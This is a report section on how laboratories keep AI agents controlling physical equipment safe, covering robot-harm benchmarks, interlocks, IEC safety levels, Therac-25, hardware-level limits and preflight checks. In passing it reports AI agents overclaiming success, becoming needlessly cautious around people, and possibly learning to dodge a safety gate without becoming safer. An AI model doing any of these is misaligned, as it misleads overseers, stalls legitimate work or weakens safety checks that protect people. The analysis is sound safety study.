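To find out how often models do notice, Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. In one task, the robot has to move a cup to a coaster, and a laptop lies between them. In another, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put inside. In the first round of a third task, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and in the second, a person asks the robot to put the pan in their hands. Without added safeguards, the six models caused harm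 in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

Even the lowest of these rates is unacceptable for a machine that could injure someone. But the model with that rate avoided harm in about nine out of ten runs, in scenes designed to be hazardous, and a speed or force limit would never detect many of those hazards. The model's judgement is therefore a useful addition to such limits.

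Models can also correct themselves after a mistake. The agent at Carnegie Mellon rejected its own dose-response curve and ran a new plate, as a careful technician would have. But self-correction depends on the model noticing that something is wrong, and that ability is uneven. In Hansen and Xu's tests, ER 2 scored 91.3% at finding the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was much worse at judging how far along a task was, choosing the right one of five stages only 57.4% of the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds that programs for detecting success are biased towards reporting it. Self-correction also happens only after the mistake, so it works best where the laboratory can start again with a fresh plate.

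Training models to be more cautious also has drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues found that some models became overly cautious on the physical robot when people were present, although the same models had proceeded smoothly in similar simulated scenes. An unnecessary stop might be harmless at a kitchen table but not in a laboratory, where the experiment keeps changing while the robot waits.

Jindal and colleagues found that every model they tested followed physical constraints better with more time to reason, and that extra training on such constraints produced models that beat all the leading ones. However, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026) argues that safety mechanisms built entirely into the model are "structurally insufficient" for robots in open-ended settings. The test results alone don't establish that claim. They show that models available in 2026 fall well short, but some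 scores are rising fast.

A better reason to expect the problem to persist is that the same model makes the plan and judges it. When Claude believed that the bubbles were a software bug, a second try seemed reasonable, and Claude would probably have given the same answer if asked to check its own plan. A better model will make such mistakes less often, but its judgement will still tend to fail when its plans do. The model's judgement may be good enough for operations whose mistakes a laboratory can easily make up for, and its refusals and requests for help are always worth taking seriously. Where a mistake could injure someone or destroy the only sample, something other than the model has to be able to stop the command.

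## What stops a dangerous command at the machine itself?

An interlock is a device or piece of logic that prevents an operation until stated conditions are met. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. Laboratories and factories used interlocks long before they had AI agents, mainly to protect people from ordinary mistakes. An interlock works the same way whether or not the agent behind a command understands the situation.

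### Mechanical, electrical and software interlocks

In a mechanical interlock, a physical part blocks the operation. Some X-ray rooms use a trapped key that both turns on the beam and unlocks the door. The key comes out of the beam's switch only in the "off" position, so nobody can take it to the door while the beam is on. Microsoft's *5.1 Robot Safety Basics* has the same rule for key-operated guards around robots, where the key may come out only once the hazard is under control and only the key may open the guard.

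An electrical interlock opens or closes a circuit. A laboratory centrifuge typically has a switch that keeps the motor off while the lid is open, and a lock that holds the lid shut until the rotor stops. Microsoft's rules require electrical locks to have a way to open in a power failure and a way to monitor whether they are locked.

A software interlock is a condition that a program checks before it sends a command. For example, a scheduling program might block a robot arm from moving to a plate reader that is still measuring another plate. Software can check things that a simple switch can't, such as whether the barcode on a plate matches the plan, and a laboratory can add a new rule in minutes. But the rule works only if the program is correct, the computer is running and its information is up to date. An agent with permission to edit the program could also remove the rule, even by accident.

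Every interlock checks a condition that usually means the machine is safe, but sometimes the condition is met when the machine isn't safe. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry based on a US regulator's record, describes a 2019 accident in which a worker troubleshooting a laser went inside the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker. A closed door normally means that people are outside, but any controller that assumed so here would have been wrong.

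### Separate safety systems in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries add a second system, called a safety instrumented system, whose only function is to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. In a vessel heated by steam to 80 °C, for example, the normal control system reads a thermometer and continually adjusts a steam valve to keep the vessel near that temperature. The safety instrumented system has its own thermometer, its own logic and its own valve on the steam line. If its thermometer reads above a set limit, such as 110 °C, it closes its valve and brings the vessel to a safe state. It must finish within the process safety time, before the hazardous event would occur.

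IEC 61511, the process industry standard for these safety systems, requires them to be independent of normal control, because a single fault could otherwise both cause a danger and disable the protection against it. Suppose the controller and the safety system share one thermometer, and it gets stuck at 70 °C. The controller responds by adding steam, and the safety system does nothing because it also reads 70 °C.

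A shared valve causes the same trouble if it jams open, since neither system can then stop the steam. With shared logic, one frozen computer disables both systems, and anyone who can change the control program may also be able to change the 110 °C limit. This last problem matters more with an AI agent, because much of its work is writing and changing programs.

If two separate thermometers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty when needed, and the faults are independent, both will be faulty only 1 time in 10,000. With one shared thermometer, the chance is 1 in 100. Real faults are rarely fully independent. Two thermometers of the same model in the same dirty pipe may clog together, so engineers often use different types in different places. IEC 61511 allows some sharing, but only if an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

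### How reliable a safety function has to be

IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that is rarely needed, the level depends on the probability that it fails when it is needed:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
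| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A level describes a complete function, from the sensor to the valve, such as "close the steam valve above 110 °C", so it makes little sense to call a thermometer or a program "level 2" by itself. Only dangerous failures count toward the level. A valve that closes when it shouldn't may ruin a batch, but it doesn't leave the vessel unprotected.

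To find out which level they need, engineers often use a layers-of-protection calculation. A protection layer is a safeguard able to prevent the accident even if the controller and all the other safeguards fail. Suppose the controller of a reactor has a dangerous fault 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator misses it 1 time in 10. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve should open, but it fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of accidents is

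0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or one in 10,000 years. If the company will accept only 0.000002 accidents a year, it needs another layer whose probability of failure is at most

0.000002 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.02

or 1 in 50. That falls within level 1. The label alone isn't enough, though. A level 1 function that fails 1 time in 10 would leave the plant with 0.00001 accidents a year, five times the target.

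The multiplication also assumes that every layer is able to stop the accident being considered. The rupture disk at T2 Laboratories would not have counted as a layer, because it was set to break at a pressure too high to save the reactor.

### What if the controller is an AI agent?

The figure of 0.1 faults a year is conventional for an ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, a plant can't assume that its control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year, unless the system meets the requirements for safety systems.

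No comparable figure seems to exist for an AI agent in the controller's place. The robot benchmarks measure how often models cause harm in scenes designed to be hazardous, and nobody knows how often such scenes come up in a year of laboratory work. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) comes a little closer, reporting that Claude tried roughly 12,500 settings while tuning a laser and none of them made the laser jump to a wrong frequency. If those trials were independent, the chance of a jump would be below about 1 in 4,000 per setting, with 95% confidence. But this figure covers only one laser, operated inside limits that people had chosen, and it isn't a rate of dangerous faults because a jump would have been easy to correct.

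With the operator and relief valve from the example, the unknown fault rate makes an enormous difference:

| Dangerous faults by the controller | Accidents a year without another layer | Allowed failures of the extra layer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 0.0001 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| 1 a year | 0.001 | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| 12 a year | 0.012 | 1 in 6,000 | 3 |
| 52 a year | 0.052 | 1 in 26,000 | 4 |

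The bottom rows are probably too optimistic. An operator who hears alarms every week may well miss more than 1 in 10. Probabilities of failure on demand are also meant for functions needed no more than about once a year. A routine test will probably find a jammed safety valve if nobody needs the valve for years, but if an agent needs it every week, the accident will happen before the test. For functions in frequent use, IEC 61508 therefore limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

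IEC 61511 also tells designers to avoid relying on level 4 where they reasonably can. A company that expected a dangerous fault every week would do better to keep the agent away from that reactor or use a much smaller reactor.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traced the history of the machine and its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL).

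An earlier model, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but mainly for convenience. It had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these functions and didn't duplicate all of the old hardware safeguards. The software let several tasks read and change the same memory without proper coordination, so the outcome could depend on which task reached it first. These timing errors played an important part in the accidents.

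Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognized the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. The comparison is unusually clean because both machines had the same error, but patients died only on the Therac-25, where software had taken over from the hardware interlocks.

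AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying either number. The company had sold 11 machines, which had been in use for less than five years by the time of the last accident. There was therefore at least one massive overdose for about every nine machine-years of use, out of a total of under 55.

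Confidence in the software also delayed the response. When the first patient said the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible. AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, the same thing about another suspected overdose. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL again claimed that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, four days before the second Tyler overdose.

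Fixing each bug as it turned up didn't make the machine safe. The eventual repairs included a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after a single pulse, even if the bug responsible had not been found. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent safeguard against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

Laboratories that rely on hardware safeguards should check whether software controls those safeguards. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, some thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

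### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard puts limits in the driver, the software that passes an agent's commands to a device. The driver offers two basic kinds of command, "read" to get a value such as the temperature and "write" to set one. Users also describe the device in plain language, including facts the code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. They can write these notes themselves or have an agent interview them.

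The driver uses the notes to produce a reference file for the agent. According to Anthropic, the file lists what the device can measure, what can be adjusted and which safety limits will be enforced. A manufacturer could use it to limit the speed and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm, as TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* explains.

The limits apply whether or not the agent reads or obeys the file. QuEra reports that the standard enforces a device's limits, interlocks and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model". *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* gives the example of a microscopy laboratory at the Janelia Research Campus, where the limits keep an agent from accidentally raising the laser power enough to bleach a sample.

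An agent can send commands through a tool-calling protocol, a command line or a script. If all three go through the driver, the limits should also apply to each movement inside a script, which is an advantage over reviewing tool calls.

Older standards for connecting instruments, such as SiLA 2, were designed for ordinary workflow software with a fixed set of actions. The developers of another protocol argue that SiLA 2 has no way to state physical safety limits for each capability, but they are competitors, so their assessment deserves some caution.

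The limits in the new standard are only as accurate as the notes they come from. If someone enters a maximum of 200 °C instead of 120 °C, the driver will enforce the wrong limit. Limiting commands also can't stop a process that has started to run by itself. For example, capping a heater's setting at 60 °C won't cool a runaway reaction.

It is also unclear how independent the enforcement is. A driver that both carries and checks commands is the kind of shared component that IEC 61511 warns against, even if the model has no influence on the check. QuEra (2026) adds in a press release that agents work within the declared limits "by default", which leaves unclear who can change the default.

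### Six faults out of six

A team at Carnegie Mellon University ran the only published safety test of the standard. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the software company noze, lists the six faults the team deliberately created: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

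This is the right kind of test because it measures what happens when something is wrong, rather than how often the experiment succeeds. But six cases are weak evidence. If they were a random sample of all possible faults, a system that missed 39% of faults would still have a 5% chance of blocking all six (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails at most 1 time in 50, as in the reactor example, the team would have needed about 150 tests without a miss.

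The team also chose the six faults rather than sampling them at random, and all six were present before the run began. But the foaming samples at Genentech became a problem in the middle of a run, when every device was connected and every plate was in place. The Carnegie Mellon result gives no evidence that the same checks would have caught the foaming.

Outsiders can't settle these questions by reading the standard. When noze checked on 29 August 2026, two days after the announcement, Anthropic had not published the specification, a written security model, or tests for whether a driver conforms to the standard. On 20 November, Anthropic still described the standard on its page as a research preview. The company plans to make it open source and release findings from the preview as part of its safety guidance.

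### AI that already runs industrial plant

AI controlled industrial equipment for years before language-model agents were used in laboratories. In 2018, Google and DeepMind reported that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and picked the actions that would save the most energy within a set of safety constraints.

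The AI system checked its chosen actions against constraints that the operators had written, and the data centre's local control system checked them again against its own constraints. Operators could take over at any time, and the plant could fall back on its ordinary rules. The operators also kept the AI within a narrower range than necessary, giving up some savings for reliability. Energy savings still grew from about 12% at first to about 30% after nine months.

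In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the materials company JSR let an AI control a chemical plant's distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days. Existing automatic methods had not controlled this column well, so experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. The plant's owner adopted the system for regular use in 2023. In 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Saudi Aramco announced that several AI controllers of this type were working together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

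These results show that a plant can benefit from a controller whose reasoning nobody fully understands, as long as conventional limits constrain it. They apply less to language-model agents. The Yokogawa system adjusts a few valves on one column, so engineers can list its possible outputs and set a range for each. They can't do the same for an agent that writes its own procedures, and a sequence of steps can be dangerous even if each step is within limits.

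QuEra avoided part of this problem by having an agent write the laser controller as a fixed script, which people can inspect and which runs without a language model. In 700 trials, the script never reported success when the frequency was wrong. If false success is the dangerous failure, its rate is below about 1 in 230, with 95% confidence, for disturbances like those the team tested. QuEra could measure this because the script stays the same from one trial to the next. The behaviour of an agent that chooses new actions each time is much harder to measure.

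### Can AI be part of the safety function?

All these arrangements keep the AI outside the safety system, and existing standards give little support for putting it inside. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which rates software techniques for each safety integrity level, lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. The entry covers only that use of AI and is much older than today's language models.

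ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop one, and AI outside the function that can still affect it. An agent running a reactor under a separate safety system would normally be in the third category, because the safety system has to work each time the agent has a fault. With enough separation, an AI may have no effect on the safety function.

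The 2024 report also classifies AI technologies by whether engineers can show that they are safe. Existing standards may be sufficient for a simple model. More complex models need additional methods, and for some technologies no known set of methods is enough. A large language model probably belongs in this last group, which would make it a poor choice for deciding when to close the steam valve. The report offers only guidance. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements.

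Binding rules will arrive sooner in Europe, where the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. For high-risk categories, manufacturers will no longer be able to simply declare that their own product complies. TNW argues that a Model Hardware Standard file that limits a robot arm's speed performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have produced a regulated safety component. That could well be right, but the AI-specific rules may not apply, because a fixed speed limit involves no machine learning, even when it blocks commands from an AI.

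## How can an action be checked before it runs?

Most interlocks and driver limits check one command at a time. They can keep a heater below 60 °C, but they usually can't detect that step 40 of a program will drive a robot arm into a plate that step 12 left in the way. A preflight check, an automatic test of a proposed action before it reaches the equipment, can cover the whole program. If it finds an error, the agent can correct the plan before the error damages any samples.

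### A permit for each script

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a preflight check for an agent that runs quantum physics experiments. At Duke University, the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked with a calcium ion and a molecular ion, charged particles that electric fields hold in a vacuum while lasers cool and probe them. The team also installed the software on an ion-trap system at the University of Maryland and tested the controls there without ions.

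The agent writes its own control programs in Python instead of choosing from ready-made routines, so nobody can list in advance everything it might ask of the hardware. A program called the safety filter sits between the agent and the control system, and the agent has no other connection to the equipment. Suppose the agent wants to sweep a laser through a range of frequencies to find the one that the ion absorbs. The script then goes through five steps:

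1. The agent submits the script as a tool call.
2. The filter reads the code without running it and rejects the script if it contains forbidden instructions, such as commands to the host computer's operating system.
3. The filter runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer, with software models in place of the real devices. The simulator lists every operation the hardware would perform, including each frequency, voltage and pulse, and when it would happen.
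4. The filter compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that device. Two devices of the same type can have different limits.
5. If every value is within its limits, the filter issues an authorization token, a permit that works only for this exact command. The control system runs the script, which uses up the token.

The filter blocks the script if any value exceeds its limit. It also blocks the script if a device has no listed limits or the simulation gives no clear result, but in these cases it passes the decision to a person. A person must also approve the use of any instrument that the simulator doesn't cover, as well as the most sensitive operations, such as switching off the field that holds the ions, which would lose all of them. The laboratory keeps some especially hazardous hardware away from the agent altogether. A token from a person can allow several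 uses and stays valid across sessions unless someone revokes it.

Because the token is tied to the exact command, changing even one character of a script means it needs a new check. Otherwise, an agent could get a script approved, make a last-minute correction and run a version that nobody had checked.

The automatic decision doesn't use a language model, so the same script and limits always give the same answer. The filter rejected none of 631 realistic calibration scripts. If those scripts are typical of the agent's work, the filter would wrongly reject fewer than about 1 in 210 scripts, with 95% confidence.

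The filter also left the agent enough freedom to be useful. The agent built a full set of calibration routines, from cooling the ions to measuring how long the calcium ion keeps its quantum state. With repeated advice from people, it then cancelled magnetic interference from the power line, so the ion kept its state almost ten times longer, for about 1.5 milliseconds.

### What an approved script can still do

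The filter guarantees only that a script won't push a listed device past its limits. A script that passes can still run a pointless experiment, because the simulator lists the instructions to the lasers but doesn't model what the light does to the ion.

Wang and colleagues expect the agent to notice such mistakes from its results, but it didn't always do so. During the work on magnetic interference, it repeatedly declared that it had found the best solution when it had only exhausted one approach, and people had to redirect it. When the team later gave the model the same problems in a fresh conversation, it solved them. A poor measurement in this experiment mostly wastes time, since the apparatus can repeat it. An agent that learned from its results in the same way while working with an irreplaceable sample might notice its mistake only after using up the sample.

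The simulator also has to assume the result of each measurement. Its model of the light detector always reports zero photons, so a simulated script follows only the path for a dark ion. Suppose a script applies a strong pulse if the ion is bright. That pulse would never appear in the simulator's list, so the filter could not compare it with the limit.

Simulating every path quickly becomes impractical. A script with *n* yes-or-no measurements can have up to 2^*n* paths, which is more than a million for 20 measurements. If a loop repeats until a measurement gives the desired result, the number of paths isn't fixed. The filter therefore guarantees safety only for scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements made during the run, and it rejects scripts in which it recognizes such a dependence. This was no obstacle at Duke, because the calibration scripts fix every operation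 before they read any result. It would be a serious restriction for a chemist who wants to add acid until a solution reaches pH 5.

Another weakness is that old approvals remain valid after an operator tightens a limit, until someone deletes them. The filter stores approved scripts and gives an identical copy a new token without simulating it again. For example, if the filter approved a script that uses 9 volts when a device's limit was 10, the script would still get a token after the operator lowered the limit to 8. The team accepts this because repeating every simulation after each change would slow down routine tuning. But operators often tighten a limit because they have just discovered a problem, which is when an old approval may be most dangerous.

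The shortcut also means that single-use tokens don't stop the agent from repeating an action, since it can submit the same script again and receive another token. Repeating a dispense would do harm, though repeating a laser sweep doesn't.

The filter checks only what each script commands, so it doesn't account for settings left over from an earlier run. Several channels can feed the same laser beam, and the filter limits their combined power only if the operator has written such a limit. Wang and colleagues also seem to contradict themselves about devices the operator hasn't listed. They write in their description of the design that the filter blocks commands to these devices and prompts a person, but they write in their list of limitations that the commands pass. Anyone who adopts the design would need to find out which is true.

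### Simulating the process as well as the commands

*Safe-SDL* proposes a more ambitious check called CRUTD, which has six phases:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Create | The agent requests a change, such as a new temperature |
| Read | The system records the current state and locks the equipment so that no other program can use it |
| Undergo | A digital twin simulates the whole change, including the states in between |
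| Test | The system compares the simulated states with the safety limits |
| Do | The equipment carries out the operation while sensors look for departures from the prediction |
| Confirm | The system checks that the result matches the target, then releases the equipment |

The trapped-ion filter checks what a script tells the devices to do, while CRUTD also checks what is supposed to happen to the material. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an agent asks to add all of a catalyst to a reactor at once. The twin predicts that the temperature would reach 300 °C, more than the cooling could handle, so the system rejects the request and suggests adding the catalyst more slowly. The system then approves the agent's next plan, which spreads the addition over 30 minutes. No limit on a single command would have caught the problem, because the same catalyst in the same reactor was dangerous only when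 added too fast.

*Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction, and it leaves deployment results to a later version of the paper. The example therefore illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works.

CRUTD is structured like a database transaction, which has four guarantees. A transaction happens completely or not at all (atomicity), it leaves the data in a permitted state (consistency), simultaneous transactions don't interfere with each other (isolation), and a completed change survives a crash (durability). Some of these guarantees suit a laboratory better than others.

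Isolation works fairly well. If one agent has locked the plate reader, another can't put a second plate into it. But a lock doesn't stop a sample from evaporating or reacting while the simulation runs, so the state the system recorded beforehand can go out of date. *Safe-SDL* recommends simple models that take less than a second for routine operations and detailed, slower ones for dangerous operations. The recorded state is therefore likely to be most out of date for the most dangerous operations.

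Consistency depends on how accurate the twin is, and durability is hardly a problem, since a dispensed liquid stays dispensed. The comparison fails for atomicity. The system can cancel a request completely up to the end of the Test phase, because nothing has moved, but it may not be able to once the Do phase begins.

*Safe-SDL* prescribes "appropriate rollback" for failures in both testing and execution. But if a robot is adding three reagents to a flask and the run fails after the second, the system can at best record what probably went into the flask and keep it locked. If the system released the flask, as a database releases a record after a rollback, another agent might use it as though it were clean.

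The Confirm phase is also limited, because the system can confirm only what its instruments can measure. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made both the intended product and an unwanted one of exactly the same mass. The laboratory's mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, couldn't distinguish them, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second analytical method that doesn't depend on mass.

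### What the simulations leave out

Digital twins of laboratories differ greatly in what they include. The one in *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) has a liquid handler, a robot arm, and machines that seal plates and peel off the seals. The same scheduling software runs the real laboratory and the simulated one. Only the connections to the robots differ, so a protocol goes through the same steps and error handling in both.

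The simulation stops if objects collide unexpectedly, a robot reaches for a plate that isn't there, or a position is out of reach. It reports the error in plain English, and the language model revises the protocol until a run finishes without errors. A protocol that measures DNA while copying it passed this process and then completed a run on the real robots without anyone intervening.

PRISM doesn't simulate liquids, chemical reactions or biology, so a protocol that puts the wrong reagent into every well could pass as long as the robots don't collide with anything. A researcher therefore reads the final version, partly because the model may have made the experiment scientifically invalid while correcting a movement. The same risk exists wherever an agent can revise its plan until a check passes, because any remaining errors are ones the check can't detect.

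张 reports that the digital twin in Google's VERID records the position of the robot arm, the volume and type of liquid in each well, and the number of pipette tips left. Before VERID sends a command, it checks for collisions, attempts to draw up air instead of liquid, and containers that don't match. If the agent changes its plan after seeing a result, VERID has to check the state of the equipment and samples again.

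A simulated run would catch many ordinary mistakes, such as drawing from a well that an earlier step emptied. But VERID calculates the volumes from the commands, so if a dispense fails without an error message, the digital twin is wrong from then on. VERID executes only what passes a simulated run, so the dye dilution with the blocked pipette tips must have passed one. The twin evidently didn't include the small height differences between the pipetting channels.

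More detailed physics would help with some of this. In *MATTERIX*, Darvish, Sohal and colleagues (2026) simulate liquids and powders as large numbers of particles, and also model heat transfer and basic reaction rates. They argue that laboratories need such tools because developing a procedure on real equipment is slow; one of their own robotic workflows took three years to build without a simulation.

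For chemistry, MATTERIX relies on a database of known reactions and approximate rates. Many self-driving laboratories look for new materials and reactions, which the database doesn't contain. Even a familiar process may involve a reaction that nobody put into the model. A simulation of the reactor at T2 Laboratories could have reproduced the intended reaction accurately and still omitted the second, more violent one. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about the heat from new reactions until someone has measured it. This is sensible, but it rules out some of the experiments that these laboratories exist to do.

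*Safe-SDL* also proposes comparing every prediction with what happened and restricting the laboratory's operations if the two keep diverging. The comparison should reveal a heater slowly wearing out or a sensor that drifts, but it's less useful for an operation the laboratory performs only once.

The trapped-ion filter needs to model much less physics because it checks only commands. But its simulator doesn't reproduce every advanced feature of the device drivers, so the list it produces can differ from what the hardware would do.

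### Checking the logic of an experiment

A robot can make every movement correctly and still ruin an experiment. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, usually includes a control well with no DNA in it. If copies appear in that well, something has contaminated the experiment. A robot that uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control causes this contamination, even though the program is valid code and no robot collides with anything.

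*AEGIS* checks for errors of this kind before a run. Its developers wrote 22 rules for common laboratory tests, such as changing the tip between any DNA sample and the control. A language model receives the rules, a guide to the robot's programming commands and the protocol's code. It identifies which test the protocol performs, checks the code against each rule and lists any violations.

The developers tried this on 24 protocols. They planted one error in each of 13, and they took the other 11, which were supposedly correct, mostly from the robot manufacturer's tutorials and library. Two of the tutorials turned out to contain a genuine error, so there were really 15 faulty protocols and 9 correct ones. With the rules, the best models found all 15 faulty protocols and raised one false alarm. This gives an F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, of

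2 × 15 ÷ (2 × 15 + 1 false alarm + 0 missed errors) = 0.97

where 1 would be perfect. All five models found every planted error even without the rules, but they raised more false alarms:

| Model | False alarms with the rules | False alarms without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| o4-mini | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
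| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

A simple program that searched the code for forbidden patterns, without a language model, missed five errors. Finding most of them required following the code through a loop or from one function to another. Combining the rules with a language model works because the rules specify what matters and the model can follow the code. Nemotron-3 Ultra, which anyone can download, did as well as the best commercial models, although it took about 57 seconds per protocol and GPT-4o took 6. Either is fast enough for a check before a run of several hours.

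The score is weaker evidence about errors in general. Each planted error broke one of the rules the checker had been given, and 13 errors can't have covered all 22 rules. The sample is also small, so a checker that missed 18% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of finding all 15 (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05).

False alarms could become a burden, even though *AEGIS* describes its own as harmless and a delay before a run starts is certainly less disruptive than one in the middle. If a laboratory submitted 90 correct protocols a day and the checker wrongly flagged one in nine, someone would have to look into ten false alarms daily and might start to dismiss them without reading them.

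A rule about fresh tips also can't detect a blocked tip. *AEGIS* adds a camera to watch for physical faults during the run.

### When the checker and the planner share a mistake

A preflight check that shares information with the agent has the same weakness as a safety system that shares a thermometer with the controller.

In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm prepares solutions by pouring liquids into a beaker, weighing the beaker and measuring the solution's pH. Before each action, a safety gate checks that the command is complete and correctly formatted, that it suits the current stage of the experiment, and that the action is physically possible in the laboratory's current state. The second check, for example, prevents the arm from picking up the pH meter while it is holding a test tube.

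The trapped-ion simulator requires measurement results to be assumed in advance. The gate avoids this because it checks one action at a time, and the pH meter's reading updates the recorded state before the agent chooses its next action. This suits slow work with a robot arm but would be far too slow for ion experiments, where operations can follow each other within nanoseconds.

However, the agent and the gate both rely on the same record of the laboratory, which software builds from camera images and instrument readings. If the software records a beaker of acid as water, the agent plans as if the beaker held water, and the gate approves the plan on the same assumption. A more thorough gate wouldn't help, because the error is in the record.

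In a task to bring a solution to pH 5, the gate blocked 15 actions by an agent based on Qwen3.5, two by an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agents could use notes from earlier experiments, the numbers fell to two, zero and zero, respectively. Each number appears to come from a single run, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance.

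A drop in blocked actions is also hard to interpret, because the count doesn't include bad actions that the gate let through. The notes record why the gate blocked earlier actions, so an agent might learn from them how to avoid being blocked without becoming safer in other respects. The developers acknowledge that their hand-written rules may not cover new operations or new kinds of failure.

*AEGIS* uses a language model to do the checking, so it can share a weakness with the planner. If the same model wrote the protocol, it may miss its own mistakes for the same reason it made them. The benchmark doesn't show how often this happens, because people planted most of the errors. The written rules give some protection, and a laboratory could also use a model from another developer.

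PRISM's collision check is more independent because it depends on the robots' shapes and positions, not on a language model's output. It can still be wrong if someone measured the positions incorrectly. VERID's twin and the agent both use VERID's calculated figures, so they can share the same wrong volume.

The trapped-ion filter is the most independent of these checks because it has its own simulator and limits and doesn't use the agent's reasoning. It also blocks commands when the simulator is unavailable. This is the right response before an experiment begins, but it is less clearly safe once a process is under way. If a reactor were already overheating, blocking the command to open the cooling valve would make things worse.

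### Testing one script thoroughly

All these checks have to deal with plans that nobody has tried on real equipment. The alternative is to have the agent write a script, then test the script many times and run it without the agent.

QuEra's laser controller is a script of this kind. A team of four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script by hand, but according to QuEra, it could handle only the failures they had thought of. Claude then worked on a separate test system, where it caused hundreds of failures, tried a remedy for each and refined its script, sometimes overnight. QuEra says engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as success.

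In the 700 trials, the team disturbed the laser in seven ways without telling the script what had gone wrong, and the script restored the frequency 695 times. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* reports that most recoveries took less than six seconds and the hardest took about 10 to 14 seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for a human expert.

This is stronger evidence than a simulated run can give, because the tests included all the physics of the real laser, even effects that nobody understood or thought of. But the result applies only to disturbances like those tested, and if a different fault occurs, the script has no agent to work out a new response. The overall figure may also hide a higher failure rate for one kind of disturbance. If the team tested all seven kinds equally often and all five failures involved the same kind, the script would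 fail about 5% of the time for that kind.

QuEra could run so many tests because a laser set to the wrong frequency can be retuned. A laboratory can't practise 700 times on a patient's only tissue sample. It could practise with water or dye, but a script that works with water may fail with a protein solution that foams.

noze observes that in all four pilots published with Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, the agent's purpose was to produce a fixed script that then runs without it. This seems slightly too strong, since the agent at Carnegie Mellon also decided by itself to repeat an experiment. Many laboratories will probably want a similar mixture, with tested scripts for the individual operations and an agent that decides which to run. They would then still need a preflight check for the agent's choices, because a well-tested dispensing script can add the wrong liquid very precisely.

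A tested script can also become outdated, as a stored approval can in the trapped-ion filter. If someone replaces a part of the laser, the 700 trials may no longer predict how the script will behave. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* reports that QuEra hopes to reduce the need for specialists at customers' sites. The script would then run on machines that weren't part of the test, with fewer experts nearby to handle failures it can't fix.

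## Can a dangerous action be corrected instead of refused?

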